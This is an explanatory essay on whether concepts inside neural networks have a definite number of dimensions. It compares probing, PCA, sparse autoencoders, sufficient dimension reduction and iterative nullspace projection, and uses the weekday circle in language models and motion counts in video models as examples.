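# Whether a concept inside a neural network has a definite number of dimensions

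## What it means for a concept to take up dimensions

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a video clip, into an output through a series of layers, each of which computes a long list of numbers. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks work internally, look in those numbers for human concepts, such as whether a statement is true, whether a biography describes a woman, or which way a ball is rolling. They often report how many dimensions such a concept takes up. The figure varies between methods and studies, sometimes by close to a factor of ten, and researchers disagree about whether there is a correct figure.

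### Activations, directions and projections

The list of numbers that one layer computes for one input is an *activation*. In the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019, it has 768 entries for each word or piece of a word. An activation with three entries is a point in three-dimensional space, and one with 768 entries is a point in 768-dimensional space, where the same rules of geometry apply. Bau (2024), in *Geometry of Distributed Representations*, gives two reasons for treating the whole list as one object. The first is that in a feedforward network, a layer's activation determines everything the later layers compute. The second is that although some single entries track a recognisable concept, many do not.

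A *concept* here is a labelled property of inputs, a random variable with two or more values. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026) use this definition in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*. In one of their datasets, a collection of short biographies, gender has two values and profession has 28.

In a made-up network, the activations have only two entries, (s, n). The entry s is +1 for plural nouns and −1 for singular ones. The entry n is the length of the sentence, rescaled to have mean zero and variance one, and has nothing to do with grammatical number. A *linear probe* is a classifier or regressor trained to read a concept from activations by multiplying each entry by a weight and adding up the results. Here the weights (1, 0) read grammatical number perfectly. Those weights also define a direction, and "the direction" of a concept in a paper is often just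 the weights of a probe. A high probe score shows that the information can be read from the activations, but, as *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) points out, it does not show that the network uses that information. A probe can even score well by memorising which words carry which label.

A *subspace* is a flat piece of the space that passes through the origin, such as a line or a plane in a room. Its dimension is the number of independent directions needed to reach every point in it. A *concept subspace* is a subspace that supposedly carries a concept. In the toy network, it is the horizontal axis, which has dimension one.

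Suppose we now apply an *invertible linear map*, meaning one that another linear map can undo. The shear (x, y) → (x + y, y) turns each activation into (s + n, n), and subtracting the second entry from the first turns it back, so no information is lost. But the probe now has to use the weights (1, −1) to read s, while switching a noun from singular to plural still moves the activation along (1, 0). The reading direction and the moving direction, which were the same before the shear, are now 45 degrees apart, and much of the dispute about counting dimensions comes from this difference.

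A *projection* maps the whole space onto a subspace and leaves points already in that subspace unchanged, so applying it twice is the same as applying it once (P² = P). An *orthogonal* projection moves each point at right angles to the subspace. The orthogonal projection onto the horizontal axis sends (x, y) to (x, 0), so the sheared activation becomes (s + n, 0), a mixture of grammatical number and sentence length. An *oblique* projection moves points along a slant instead. The map (x, y) → (x − y, 0) moves them along (1, 1) and gives (s, 0), the concept alone. Subtracting that from the activation leaves (n, n), from which nobody can recover whether the noun was plural. LEACE, a widely used method for removing concepts, generally uses an oblique projection.

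*Covariance*, the average product of two quantities' deviations from their means, measures how much they rise and fall together. If singular and plural nouns are equally common, the two entries of the sheared activation have variances 2 and 1 and a covariance of 1. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variance, then gives roughly (0.85, 0.53) as the first direction, accounting for 87 percent of the total variance. That direction corresponds to neither grammatical number nor sentence length. But the covariance between the activation and the label s is (1, 0), because only the first entry varies with the label.

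Labels with more than two values need a numerical code, usually a *one-hot* code, in which three values become (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The covariances between the entries of the activation and the entries of the code form a matrix with one column for each entry of the code. The *rank* of this matrix is the largest number of columns that can be chosen so that none is a combination of the others. For example, a matrix with columns (1, 2) and (2, 4) has rank one, because the second column is twice the first. The entries of a one-hot code always add up to one, so one column of the covariance matrix can always be computed from the others. The rank therefore cannot exceed one for a two-valued gender label or 27 for the 28 professions, whatever the network is like, which means that the number of dimensions found depends partly on how the labels were drawn up.

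A network can also store the same concept twice. In a three-entry activation (s, s, n), where s encodes grammatical number, the concept can be read from either of the first two entries, so two lines qualify as concept subspaces if readability is the only test. Deleting the first entry leaves the concept fully readable from the second. This is called *leakage*. Deleting the diagonal direction (1, 1, 0) removes both copies. Naowarat and colleagues found something similar in the language model BERT. Two estimation methods picked out different subspaces for gender, and a probe could read gender from either one as well as it could from the full activation. Gender was still easy to read outside one subspace, but almost no information about it remained outside the other.

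### Seven weekdays on a circle

The days of the week are a better test case than grammatical number. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B place the days around a circle in calendar order. In an idealised version, the days are numbered α = 0 to 6, and day α is at the point (cos 2πα/7, sin 2πα/7). Monday is at (1, 0), Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78), Wednesday at (−0.22, 0.97), and so on to Sunday at (0.62, −0.78), with 51.4 degrees between neighbours. The spacing is less even in real networks. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) measured gaps between 44 and 60 degrees in Llama-3.1-8B.

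The continuous circle has one dimension or two, depending on the definition. Its *intrinsic dimension*, the number of coordinates needed to move along the shape locally, is one, since the angle is enough. Its *linear span*, the smallest flat subspace that contains it, has two dimensions, since no straight line contains a circle. The two counts can differ by more. *Dimensionality—neuroscience's red herring?* (Perich, 2026) describes recordings from grid cells, neurons in the rat brain that track location. PCA placed their activity in about six dimensions, while a nonlinear method showed that it lay on the surface of a doughnut, which has an intrinsic dimension of two.

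The week, however, has only seven days. Seven isolated points have intrinsic dimension zero, because you can't move from any of them without leaving the set, though their linear span still has dimension two. So the intrinsic dimension of "weekday" is one if the network uses the arcs between the days and zero if it doesn't. Engels and colleagues at first saw nothing between adjacent days. They then fed Mistral 7B phrases that put "very early" or "very late" before a day, and the activations shifted towards the previous or the next day, as if the circle represented time throughout the week.

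Gupta and colleagues tested that reading and rejected it. They fitted a curve through the seven days and moved an activation around it at constant speed at layer 2 of Llama-3.1-8B. The output of later layers barely changed near each day and changed quickly between days. Clock times shifted activations around the circle by at most 6.3 degrees, and irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" shifted them about as much. The clearest result came from sentences about when a train leaves. Pushing the activation halfway to the next or previous day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large push along a direction outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours.

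This evidence favours seven separate states, with some reservations. The clicks partly reflect the output scores of the weekday names themselves, and a push close to the output, at layer 28, gives a much smoother response. The states are also not quite points. When a sentence hedges between two days ("usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday"), the activation moves inwards along one day's spoke instead of round the arc, and at an even split it lies 21 to 27 percent closer to the centre. A spoke has intrinsic dimension one, but that dimension runs towards the centre rather than around the circle. Engels and colleagues also noticed a direction of overall intensity that sets the radius, so the full shape resembles a cone, whose surface has intrinsic dimension two and linear span three. The idealised circle is still the right example to keep using, though it is not a complete description of any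 network.

### Four ways to count

There are four main kinds of methods for counting dimensions. PCA counts the directions along which activations vary a lot, whatever causes the variation. Probe-based methods count the directions that a small model trained on the activations can use to predict the concept's label. Methods built on *sparse autoencoders*, networks that rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, count the dictionary entries that respond to the concept. Intervention methods count the directions along which an experimenter has to swap activations between two inputs to change the output as if the concept had changed.

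Three of these can give a count of two for the weekday circle. PCA finds two directions in the idealised case, and a probe that predicts the sine and cosine of the angle uses two. Engels and colleagues overwrote only the two circular coordinates in early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and set everything else to its average. This shifted the models' answers to weekday arithmetic almost as much as replacing the entire layer did. The dictionary, however, uses more than two entries. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained sparse autoencoders only on points from a circle in a plane. Dictionaries with 4, 8 and 24 entries each spread their entries around the circle, with every entry covering its own arc, and the larger dictionaries did slightly better on the training objective.

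Agreement is less common outside such clean cases. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) counted the dimensions of answer correctness in language models with a supervised projection onto the directions that vary most with the label, and with distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns which subspace to swap. Erasing a single direction also brought detection down to chance, but they do not treat this as a count, because removing one direction can be enough for a two-valued concept even if the network's mechanism has eight dimensions. For video models, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (*Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, 2026) and Alam (*Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*, 2026) each trained a probe to tell physically possible clips from impossible ones, removed its direction, and repeated this until the probe failed.

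| Concept | Method | Directions or dimensions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness of an answer | Erasure (directions removed to reach chance) | 1 | Cho and colleagues |
| Correctness of an answer | Supervised projection | 2 to 8 | Cho and colleagues |
| Correctness of an answer | DAS | 1 to 5 | Cho and colleagues |
| Physical plausibility of a video | Repeated probing and removal | about 20 | Joseph and colleagues |
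| Physical plausibility of a video | Repeated probing and removal | 2 to 3 | Alam |
| Direction of motion | Repeated probing and removal, a third of the way through the network | 40 to 50 | Joseph and colleagues |
| Direction of motion | Repeated probing and removal, near the output | up to 80 | Joseph and colleagues |

The two plausibility figures come from the same benchmark but different networks, and Alam's network is smaller and weaker, so these two figures alone are not enough to separate the effect of the method from the effect of the model.

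There are three ways to interpret a table like this. The first is that each concept has one true number of dimensions, which better methods will converge on. *MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark for locating concepts in activations, assumes this by giving every concept a structure of some dimensionality r. The second is that the count is a product of the procedure. The best evidence for this view is a proof by Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*, that a shear like the one above can raise the count from one to two without destroying any information. The third is that several kinds of dimension are each well defined and need not be equal. Perich takes this view of the grid cells, for which he finds "at least three valid answers".

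The choice between these views matters for concept erasure, which has to remove a definite number of dimensions. Someone who wants a program to predict professions from biographies without using gender can edit the activations so that gender is no longer readable. Removing too few dimensions lets a freshly trained probe still find gender, while removing too many may also remove information about professions. The same problem arises in the idealised week. If an engineer reads that the circle is one-dimensional and therefore deletes only the horizontal axis, the remaining vertical coordinate still has a different value for each of the seven days. Noise would make Tuesday and Wednesday, which are 0.19 apart, hard to distinguish long before it did the same to Wednesday and Saturday, which are ten times as far apart.

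## The view that each concept has one true dimension

The case for a single correct figure starts from a picture of how activations come about. Michaud and colleagues write each activation x as a sum of features:

x = Σᵢ Sᵢ fᵢ

Sᵢ is a matrix whose dᵢ columns span the subspace of feature i. The list fᵢ holds dᵢ numbers that vary from input to input and are all zero on most inputs. A feature that is either present or absent, such as "this text is in French", has dᵢ = 1. The idealised weekday circle has dᵢ = 2, and fᵢ holds the two coordinates of the day. If trained networks build their activations like this, the dimension of "weekday" is dᵢ, and a method that returns a different number is wrong.

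Michaud and colleagues assume this view without arguing for it, because they study how sparse autoencoders behave if it holds. They also assume that different features occupy subspaces at right angles, though they note that real features don't. They do not know what shapes features take in real networks. The essay *Or, partly against discussion about generic “features” in mechanistic interpretability* is more sceptical. Its author knows of no feature outside toy models trained on algorithmic tasks that anyone can definitively call a true building block of a computation.

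The equation also needs a rule for when a feature has to be split. Otherwise, we can stack two one-dimensional features into a single two-dimensional one without changing the sum, so the numbers dᵢ mean little.

### Features that do not split

Engels and colleagues proposed such a rule in 2024. They call a feature *reducible* if some rotation and shift of its coordinates divides them into two groups, a and b, that are either independent or form a *mixture*. The groups are independent if p(a, b) = p(a)p(b), as might hold for the latitude and longitude of places. They form a mixture if b is exactly zero on some fraction of the inputs, and those inputs make up a lower-dimensional piece separate from the rest. Breed of dog, for example, is a mixture if every breed has its own axis and only one axis is active at a time. A feature that no rotation and shift can divide in either way is *irreducible*,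 and on this view its number of coordinates is its true dimension.

Real data rarely meet either condition exactly, so Engels and colleagues measured how close a feature comes. Their separability index is the smallest mutual information between a and b over all rotations. Mutual information is how much knowing one quantity reveals about another. For a two-dimensional feature, their mixture index is the largest share of points that fits inside a thin band around some line. Good candidates for irreducible features have a high separability index and a low mixture index. Among 1,000 groups of dictionary entries from GPT-2, the circles they had already picked out by eye, for weekdays, months and years of the twentieth century, ranked 9th, 28th and 15th. A second way of combining the two scores ranked them 8th, 105th and 12th. The indices are useful for finding candidates, but a definite dᵢ requires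 each feature to be either reducible or irreducible. The indices measure only a degree of irreducibility, which Engels and colleagues concede may be subjective.

Some of their other evidence suggests that the weekday plane is more than a by-product of one fitting method. They found the circle at layer 8 of Mistral 7B in two ways, with a probe and in a plane spanned by autoencoder entries. The probe's circle worked slightly better at layer 8. But when they used both at layer 6 without refitting, moving activations around the autoencoder's plane still changed the model's answers about weekdays, while moving them around the probe's circle had almost no effect.

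Gupta and colleagues later found that the days are seven separate states, which makes the weekday example harder to classify. If the days were seven exact points, even a very narrow band around a line through any two of them would contain two sevenths of the data. On a continuous circle, that share would shrink to zero as the band narrowed. Read literally, the definition therefore makes the seven-point week a mixture, and so reducible. The feature stays irreducible only because real activations scatter around each day's point.

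The definition is also too narrow because it allows only rotations. Suppose two quantities are independent and each is spread evenly between −1 and 1. Their joint values fill a square, and the pair splits into two one-dimensional features. The shear from the toy network turns the square into a slanted parallelogram. The rotated coordinates would be independent only if the parallelogram became a rectangle, which no rotation can achieve. The same information therefore now counts as a single two-dimensional feature. Allowing any invertible linear map in place of the rotation would fix this.

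### Sufficient linear dimension

Statistics offers a definition that does not depend on coordinates in this way and needs no story about how the activations arose. Let X be the activation, written as a row of d numbers, and let Y be the concept's label. The *sufficient linear dimension*, as Jin and colleagues define it, is the smallest r for which some matrix B with d rows and r columns satisfies

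Y ⊥ X | XB

The product XB is a list of r linear readouts of the activation. The formula means that, given those r numbers, the rest of the activation adds no information about the label. In the toy network, where grammatical number and sentence length are independent, the first entry alone is enough, so the dimension is one.

No invertible linear map can change this number. Suppose an invertible matrix A turns every activation X into Z = XA. Then XB = Z(A⁻¹B), so the weights A⁻¹B give the same r readouts from Z. X and Z determine each other, so if X adds no information about Y beyond the readouts, neither does Z. Z therefore needs at most r readouts. The same argument from Z back to X shows that X needs no more than Z, so the two dimensions are equal. In the sheared toy network, the probe's weights change but the dimension stays at one.

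Statisticians have been estimating this kind of subspace since 1991, when Ker-Chau Li introduced *sliced inverse regression*. The method rescales X so that every direction has the same variance, sorts the data into slices by the value of Y, averages X within each slice, and finds the directions along which the averages differ. For the idealised week, the slices are the seven days and their averages span a plane, so the method gives the expected two dimensions. But it can miss directions. In 2005, Li, Zha and Chiaromonte considered a Y equal to the square of one readout plus noise, with X drawn from a standard Gaussian. High and low values of the readout fall into the same slices and cancel in the averages, so the method finds no direction, although the sufficient linear dimension is one. A low estimate may therefore be a failure of the estimator, and is weak evidence about whether a true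 value exists.

The statistician R. Dennis Cook treated the subspace itself as the thing to estimate. Cook's *Fisher Lecture* (2007) gives two ways to define the smallest sufficient subspace. One is to pick a sufficient subspace with the fewest dimensions, but there may be several. The other is to intersect all the sufficient subspaces. If the intersection is itself sufficient, it is called the *central subspace*. Cook preferred the intersection, partly because a subspace of minimal dimension gives the theory too little structure to build on, even when it is unique.

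Nagler, Claeskens and Gijbels (2025), in *On dimension reduction in conditional dependence models*, summarise when a central subspace exists. A sufficient subspace always exists, because the whole space is one. A central subspace may not exist, but if it does, it is unique. It is guaranteed to exist if the *support* of X, roughly the set of values X can take, is convex, meaning that it contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points. The conditions for discrete data are more complicated. Nagler and colleagues regard the cases where no central subspace exists as a conceptual difficulty with little practical relevance, since any sufficient subspace will do for prediction. That is reasonable for prediction, but whether a concept has one true subspace depends on whether a central subspace exists.

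The intersection can fail in ordinary data. Park, Park and Ahn (2025), in *Geometry-preserving and interpretable dimension reduction of compositional data*, studied proportions that add up to one, such as the shares of different bacteria in a gut sample. Dropping any one share loses no information, because the others determine it. Each choice of which share to drop gives a sufficient subspace, but these subspaces have only the origin in common, so there is no central subspace. GPT-2 has a similar redundancy because it repeatedly normalises its activations by subtracting the average entry from every entry. Before any rescaling, the results add up to zero, so the rest determine any one entry. This failure is easy to repair by counting dimensions only within the flat region where the activations lie.

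A concept may have a unique number of dimensions even where its subspace is not unique. *Sufficient Dimension Reduction with Multimodal Predictor Objects* (2026) gives an example in which a second source of data is available alongside X. Given that second source, the lines along (1, 0) and (1, 1) are each sufficient, and they meet only at the origin. Nobody could say which line is the concept's true subspace, but both have dimension one.

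### When activations take finitely many values

Language models violate the convexity condition far more seriously. The original GPT-2 takes at most 1,024 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257, so the number of possible inputs is very large but finite. Each input produces one activation at a given layer and position, so the number of possible activations there is also finite. The following derivation shows how this affects the sufficient linear dimension.

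Let x₁, …, xₘ be the possible activations, and let b be a single column of weights. Two different activations xᵢ and xⱼ have the same readout only if (xᵢ − xⱼ)b = 0, which confines b to a *hyperplane*, a flat subspace with one dimension fewer than the whole space. There are m(m − 1)/2 pairs of activations, so there are at most that many hyperplanes. A finite number of hyperplanes takes up none of the volume of the space, just as a finite number of lines takes up none of the area of a page. Almost every choice of b therefore gives each activation a different readout. That one number identifies the activation, so it contains all the information the activation carries about Y. The sufficient linear dimension is therefore at most one for every concept at every layer, and it is zero only if the activation carries no information about the concept.

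In the idealised week, the only lines in the plane that fail to separate the days are the seven that run through the centre and one of the days. The horizontal axis is one of them, since it passes through Monday and gives Tuesday and Sunday the same value. Tilting it by one degree separates all seven days.

This does not contradict the theorems about central subspaces, because a finite set of separate points is not convex. Almost every line is sufficient, and any two different lines meet only at the origin, so there is no central subspace under Cook's intersection definition. The minimal dimension is still defined, but it is one for weekdays, gender, profession and truth alike, so it is useless for comparing concepts.

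The definition puts no limit on what someone can do with a readout. After the one-degree tilt, Tuesday and Sunday are 0.027 apart on the line, compared with 1.56 in the plane. With millions of activations, values with different labels would crowd together and interleave, so reading the concept would require a lookup table and almost perfect precision. To get a meaningful number of dimensions, we have to add noise to the activations or limit how someone can use the readout.

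### Adding noise or limiting the reader

Adding noise works well for the idealised week. Suppose the seven points lie in a 768-dimensional space, each day is equally common, and every activation receives Gaussian noise of variance σ² in every direction. If μ₁ and μ₂ are the noiseless positions of Monday and Tuesday, the log-odds of Monday against Tuesday at the point x are x·(μ₁ − μ₂)/σ². The differences between the seven positions span the plane of the circle, so the minimum number of readouts is two. The noisy activations also fill the whole space, which is convex, so the central subspace exists and is unique. The dimension is two at every noise level above zero, but drops to one without noise.

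Noise helps much less when each label covers many different activations, as it does for gender or truth. The log-odds are then a difference between the logarithms of two sums, with one exponential term for every activation in each class. Unless some positions line up exactly, the log-odds stay constant along a direction only if that direction doesn't distinguish any activation in one class from any activation in the other. With thousands of varied activations there is usually no such direction, and the sufficient linear dimension rises from one to the full 768. Grammatical number in the toy network avoids this only because it is exactly independent of sentence length, and such exact independence is rare in a finite sample of real text. A useful count therefore also needs a tolerance for how much information about the label can be lost.

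Limiting the reader also rules out lookup tables. Even without noise, the best linear prediction of the day from the seven exact points uses both coordinates of the circle. But the number of dimensions then depends on what the reader has to predict and how. For a numerical concept Y, such as a year, Nagler and colleagues give an example in which the average of Y depends on one readout and its spread on another, so predicting the whole distribution takes two dimensions, although predicting the average takes only one.

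*Mutual information and task-relevant latent dimensionality* (2026) shows that a restricted reader can raise the dimension count as well as lower it. The paper estimates dimension by increasing the size of a model's summary until larger summaries capture no more of the information that two data sources share. The test data formed eight overlapping clusters on a ring. A model that summarised each source separately before comparing them gave estimates that were too high and that varied with the number of clusters. The paper conjectures that this happens because the model covers the ring with patches and treats each patch as a simple Gaussian.

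*How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) provides one of the cleaner results in favour of a definite count. It studies the sounds that decide between two forms of a word, such as "a" and "an" in English. In three models, removing a single probe direction from the vocabulary embeddings left a second linear classifier no better than chance and a small nonlinear network near chance. By both tests, the concept has one dimension. In the strict sense, the information is probably still there, because two words with different embeddings remain different after the removal unless they differed only along the removed direction. But the removal eliminated a regularity that these classifiers could learn from some words and apply to others. Defining "dimension" by that regularity seems better than using the strict sense, though it ties the result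 to the kinds of classifier used.

With enough assumptions, a concept does have a definite number of dimensions. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) models how a network picks up a task from examples in its prompt. The inputs are Gaussian, and each task is a vector of weights w = Uβ, where U has r columns and β varies from task to task. If the covariance of the inputs is known and the tasks vary in all r directions, the averages of input times output for the different tasks form a matrix of rank r, so r depends on the data and not on a stopping rule. The matrix also determines the subspace spanned by U, but not the choice of axes within it.

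Tang and colleagues then looked for such a subspace in Llama-3-8B, using prompts built from several kinds of factual relation. They corrupted the prompts and copied in part of the activation from an uncorrupted run. Copying a subspace of 68 to 73 dimensions, out of 4,096, restored 78.8 percent of the lost accuracy. Copying everything outside it restored none, and copying random subspaces of the same size restored little. This is good evidence that the subspace is not arbitrary. But it restores only most of the lost accuracy, so its size is not the exact r of the theorem, and a different target for restored accuracy could give a different size.

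### The inputs are part of the answer

Even with a fixed noise level and a fixed reader, the count depends on the set of inputs as well as the network, and Jin and colleagues state this dependence in their definitions. In the earlier example of the noisy week, with the network unchanged, if the texts mention only Monday and Tuesday, there is only one difference between positions, so the sufficient linear dimension is one. Adding any third day makes it two, and it stays two however common or rare the remaining days are.

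Someone who believes in a true dimension can reply that the inputs should cover every value of the concept. That solves the problem of missing days, but a broader collection of text also brings in new correlations. Suppose the network marks work emails along a direction outside the plane of the circle, and work emails mention Monday more often than other days. That direction now carries some information about the day, so the strict count rises to three, although the circle has not changed.

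## The view that the count comes from the procedure

The largest counts so far, for physical plausibility and direction of motion in video models, come from repeatedly probing for the concept and removing what the probe finds. The number of rounds is the *erasure count*. On the second view, this number cannot be the concept's dimension, because it depends on the analyst's choices as well as on how the network stores the concept.

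### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced the procedure, called *iterative nullspace projection* (INLP), to hide attributes such as gender from linear classifiers. Their goal was *linear guardedness*, which means that no linear classifier can predict the attribute from the edited activations better than by always guessing its most common value. For an attribute with two values, INLP works like this:

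1. Train a linear classifier to predict the attribute, and scale its weights to a vector w of length one.
2. Replace every activation x with x − (w·x)w. This is the orthogonal projection onto the *nullspace* of w, the set of points where w·x = 0.
3. The classifier now gives every activation the same score, so it is useless. Train a new one on the edited activations.
4. Repeat for a chosen number of rounds, or until a new classifier does no better than guessing.

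Each new direction is at right angles to all the earlier ones, so a single orthogonal projection removes them all. One round is often not enough, because several directions can each predict part of the attribute.

The number of rounds is an input to the original algorithm. Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds on a set of word vectors. A linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-biased from female-biased words fell from 100 to 49.3 percent, though a small nonlinear network still reached 85 percent. For the biographies dataset, they ran 100 rounds on word counts, 150 on summed word vectors and 300 on BERT activations. Each of those rounds used biographies from one randomly chosen profession, to make gender unreadable within professions too. With 28 professions, 300 rounds is about eleven per profession, so the total reflects this design as well as BERT.

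They also compared ten learned directions with ten that people had picked by hand, such as "she" minus "he". Removing the learned directions cut accuracy to 54.4 percent, while removing the hand-picked ones left it at 80.7 percent. This is good evidence that a few obvious word pairs miss much of the gender information. But Ravfogel and colleagues went further and wrote that "dozens to hundreds of orthogonal directions" span the gender subspace, treating how long the procedure ran as a fact about the word vectors.

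### How the stopping point became a dimension

This reading appears in two papers from the following year. *The Rediscovery Hypothesis* (2021) reports, for several linguistic tasks, the fewest rounds needed to reduce a probe's accuracy to that of always guessing the most common tag. Each round removed as many directions as the task has tags, so the total number of directions removed depended on the tag set as well as on the network. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) ran m rounds to build a subspace for relative clauses and called m the subspace's dimensionality. But m was a setting that the experimenters varied, and they expected later rounds to find directions more weakly associated with the concept.

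Later experiments gave reasons to doubt that the number of rounds measures anything about the concept. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) repeated the gender experiment with *mean projection*, which removes only the direction between the two classes' averages. A single mean projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP. If the number of removed directions were the dimension of gender, gender would have both 1 and 35 dimensions in the same word vectors.

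The count also depends on the size of the dataset. *What Happens to a Dataset Transformed by a Projection-based Concept Removal Method?* (2024) tracked the accuracy of classifiers on held-out parts of datasets that INLP had edited. For BERT, larger datasets needed more rounds. Accuracy fell far below chance within a few rounds instead of settling there, and for word counts it dropped to zero almost at once.

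A classifier can do worse than guessing if the edits have made the averages of two classes exactly equal over the whole dataset. Holding out one example moves the average of its class slightly away from it, so a classifier that compares the two averages will put that example in the wrong class. In this setting, accuracy keeps falling after it reaches chance, so the point where it reaches chance is a poor basis for counting a concept's dimensions.

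### Counting physics in video models

In February 2026, Joseph and colleagues used a method similar to INLP to test whether video models store physical quantities compactly, as a physics engine does. Their main model was V-JEPA 2, which learns by predicting hidden parts of videos. They counted dimensions in a version with 24 layers and 1,024 entries in each activation. To study motion, they rendered 392 short clips of a ball moving in one of eight directions. Their probe for direction has two outputs, the sine and cosine of the angle, so each round removes two dimensions. Each round removes one dimension for plausibility, which they tested on the IntPhys benchmark.

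Their counts were about 20 for plausibility and 40 to 50 for direction of motion, and they concluded from these that the network spreads direction over a high-dimensional population of features. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) has since repeated that description, calling direction a "distributed population code".

Joseph and colleagues also had evidence from steering. They picked a target angle and moved each activation, within the subspace that the probes span, so that the probes would output that angle. With clips spread over eight evenly spaced directions, the average error without any steering is 83 degrees. Steering with one probe did almost nothing to reduce the error, which stayed above 80 degrees, while steering with all of them at layer 8 brought it below 0.5 degrees.

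The error here is the difference between the target angle and the angle that a probe decodes from the altered activation. It does not measure changes in what the network predicts will happen in the video. In a stricter test, Joseph and colleagues built the steering from 240 clips and scored it on the other 103, using a new probe trained only on those 103. Steering with twenty probes reduced the error from 82.9 to 11.9 degrees.

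The stricter test is evidence that many directions in V-JEPA 2 carry information about motion, but it is weaker evidence that the concept needs all of them. A linear probe with two outputs responds to only two directions, so moving the activation along those two could make the held-out probe output any angle. Steering took many probes because the first few had different weights from the held-out one. The weights can differ because the network stores the same information redundantly, or because the probes were trained on only a few hundred clips.

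The counts for direction also vary within the study. The figure of 40 to 50 comes from a plot that stops when a probe explains less than 30 percent of the variance in its target (R² below 0.3), while the written procedure stops at 10 percent. A separate table gives 136 dimensions for direction at layer 8 and 15 for plausibility. It also lists exactly 400 dimensions for direction in each of the last four layers, which looks more like a limit on the number of rounds than a measurement. In the steering experiment, which used 240 training clips, probes at layer 8 failed after 25 rounds, or 50 dimensions.

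Alam's count of two to three for plausibility came from a weaker video model, VideoMAE, and a probe trained on equal numbers of possible and impossible clips. The weaker model could explain much of the gap. A probe that starts just above chance has little accuracy to lose, so it fails after a few rounds regardless of how the network stores the concept. Joseph and colleagues' table shows this pattern, with a plausibility count of one in each of the first five layers, before the concept becomes readable, and 15 at layer 8.

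Alam has some evidence for a compact code. Separate probes for the benchmark's three physical principles gave distinct directions, two of them 86.1 degrees apart, and three nearly independent principles would fit a count of about three. But an erasure count can be low either because a concept occupies few dimensions or because it is weakly encoded, and the count alone is not enough to determine which.

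The count also depends on which clips the analyst uses. *What, Where, and How* (2026) trained linear probes on a newer benchmark, IntPhys 2, and found that they predicted plausibility no better than chance at every depth of every video model tested, so the erasure count is zero. The probes did work, since they read several kinds of camera movement very well. The paper concludes that the signal is absent from the activations, which is too strong, because a nonlinear probe might still find it.

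### A shear that changes the count

All these comparisons change something besides the procedure, such as the model, the clips or the amount of data. Jin and colleagues avoided this problem in August 2026 with an example in which the count changes although the information about the concept stays exactly the same.

Their construction closely resembles the toy network for grammatical number. Let S and N be independent Gaussian variables with mean zero and variance one. The label is the sign of S, and N is irrelevant. For any number a, the activation is

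X_a = (S + aN, N)

At a = 0, each of the two quantities has its own entry, and a = 1 gives the toy network's shear. The map is invertible for every a, so it never destroys information.

The erasure procedure in the theorem fits a linear probe by least squares to the whole distribution, so there is no sampling error. It may add a *ridge* penalty of strength λ, which discourages large weights. It removes the probe's direction by orthogonal projection, then refits and repeats until the best weights are zero. According to the theorem, the erasure count is 1 at a = 0 and 2 at every other value of a, for every finite λ ≥ 0.

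The sufficient linear dimension stays at one, as in the toy network. The *guarding rank* is the smallest rank of a linear edit that stops a stated class of readers from recovering the concept, where an edit's rank is the number of independent directions in the changes it makes. It also stays at one, even against readers of unlimited power, because setting the first entry to zero leaves (0, N), which is independent of the label.

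In the proof, the covariance between the activation and the label is c(1, 0), where c = √(2/π), or about 0.80. But the best probe in the first round also has to cancel the aN mixed into the first entry, so its weights are proportional to (1 + λ, −a). Removing that direction leaves the perpendicular line, which runs along (a, 1 + λ). Unless a is zero, this line has a component along (1, 0), so position on it still varies with the label and a second probe can predict the label better than chance. Removing the second probe's direction then leaves no dimensions of the two-dimensional space.

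With a = 1 and no penalty, the first probe's weights are (1, −1), and the line that survives runs along (1, 1). Reading the activation along it gives (S + N) + N = S + 2N. The variance of that sum is 1 + 4 = 5, and its covariance with the label is still c. The share of the label's variance that it explains is therefore

c²/5 = (2/π)/5 ≈ 0.127

or 12.7 percent, compared with 63.7 percent for S itself. Guessing the label from the sign of S + 2N would be right about 65 percent of the time. For plausibility, Joseph and colleagues keep going until accuracy drops below 55 percent, so under their rule this leftover would earn another round.

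INLP needs a second round because its first round deletes the direction used to read the concept instead of the direction along which activations move with it. The difference between the two class averages is along (1, 0) for every a, so mean projection would remove exactly that direction and finish in one round. INLP's second round also destroys N, which removing only (1, 0) could have left intact.

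This example can explain only so much. Without a penalty, the leftover share for a shear of this form is (2/π)a² / (a² + (1 + a²)²), which peaks at about 12.7 percent when a = 1 and is almost zero for a slight shear. Jin and colleagues accept that a stopping rule based on a score could reasonably return a count of one for slight shears.

Their second theorem is closer to the procedure used for direction of motion, where the probe has several outputs and each round removes all of its directions. S and N now have r entries each, and the target is S itself. Without a shear, one round removes r dimensions. With any shear, two rounds remove 2r, which is the entire space, although the sufficient linear dimension and the guarding rank both remain r. For a probe that predicts a sine and a cosine, a shear therefore raises the number of removed dimensions from two to four.

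The error can be larger in larger spaces. In a further test, the activation had eight dimensions and the concept two, and each round removed one direction. When the researchers only rotated the space, the procedure stopped after two rounds. They then stretched some directions at least three times as much as others, using 50 different orientations for each of four strengths. The count was eight every time, because the procedure had to delete the whole space to remove the last trace of a two-dimensional concept. If something similar happens among 1,024 dimensions, a count of 20 or 50 depends a good deal on how weak a trace the analyst was willing to ignore.

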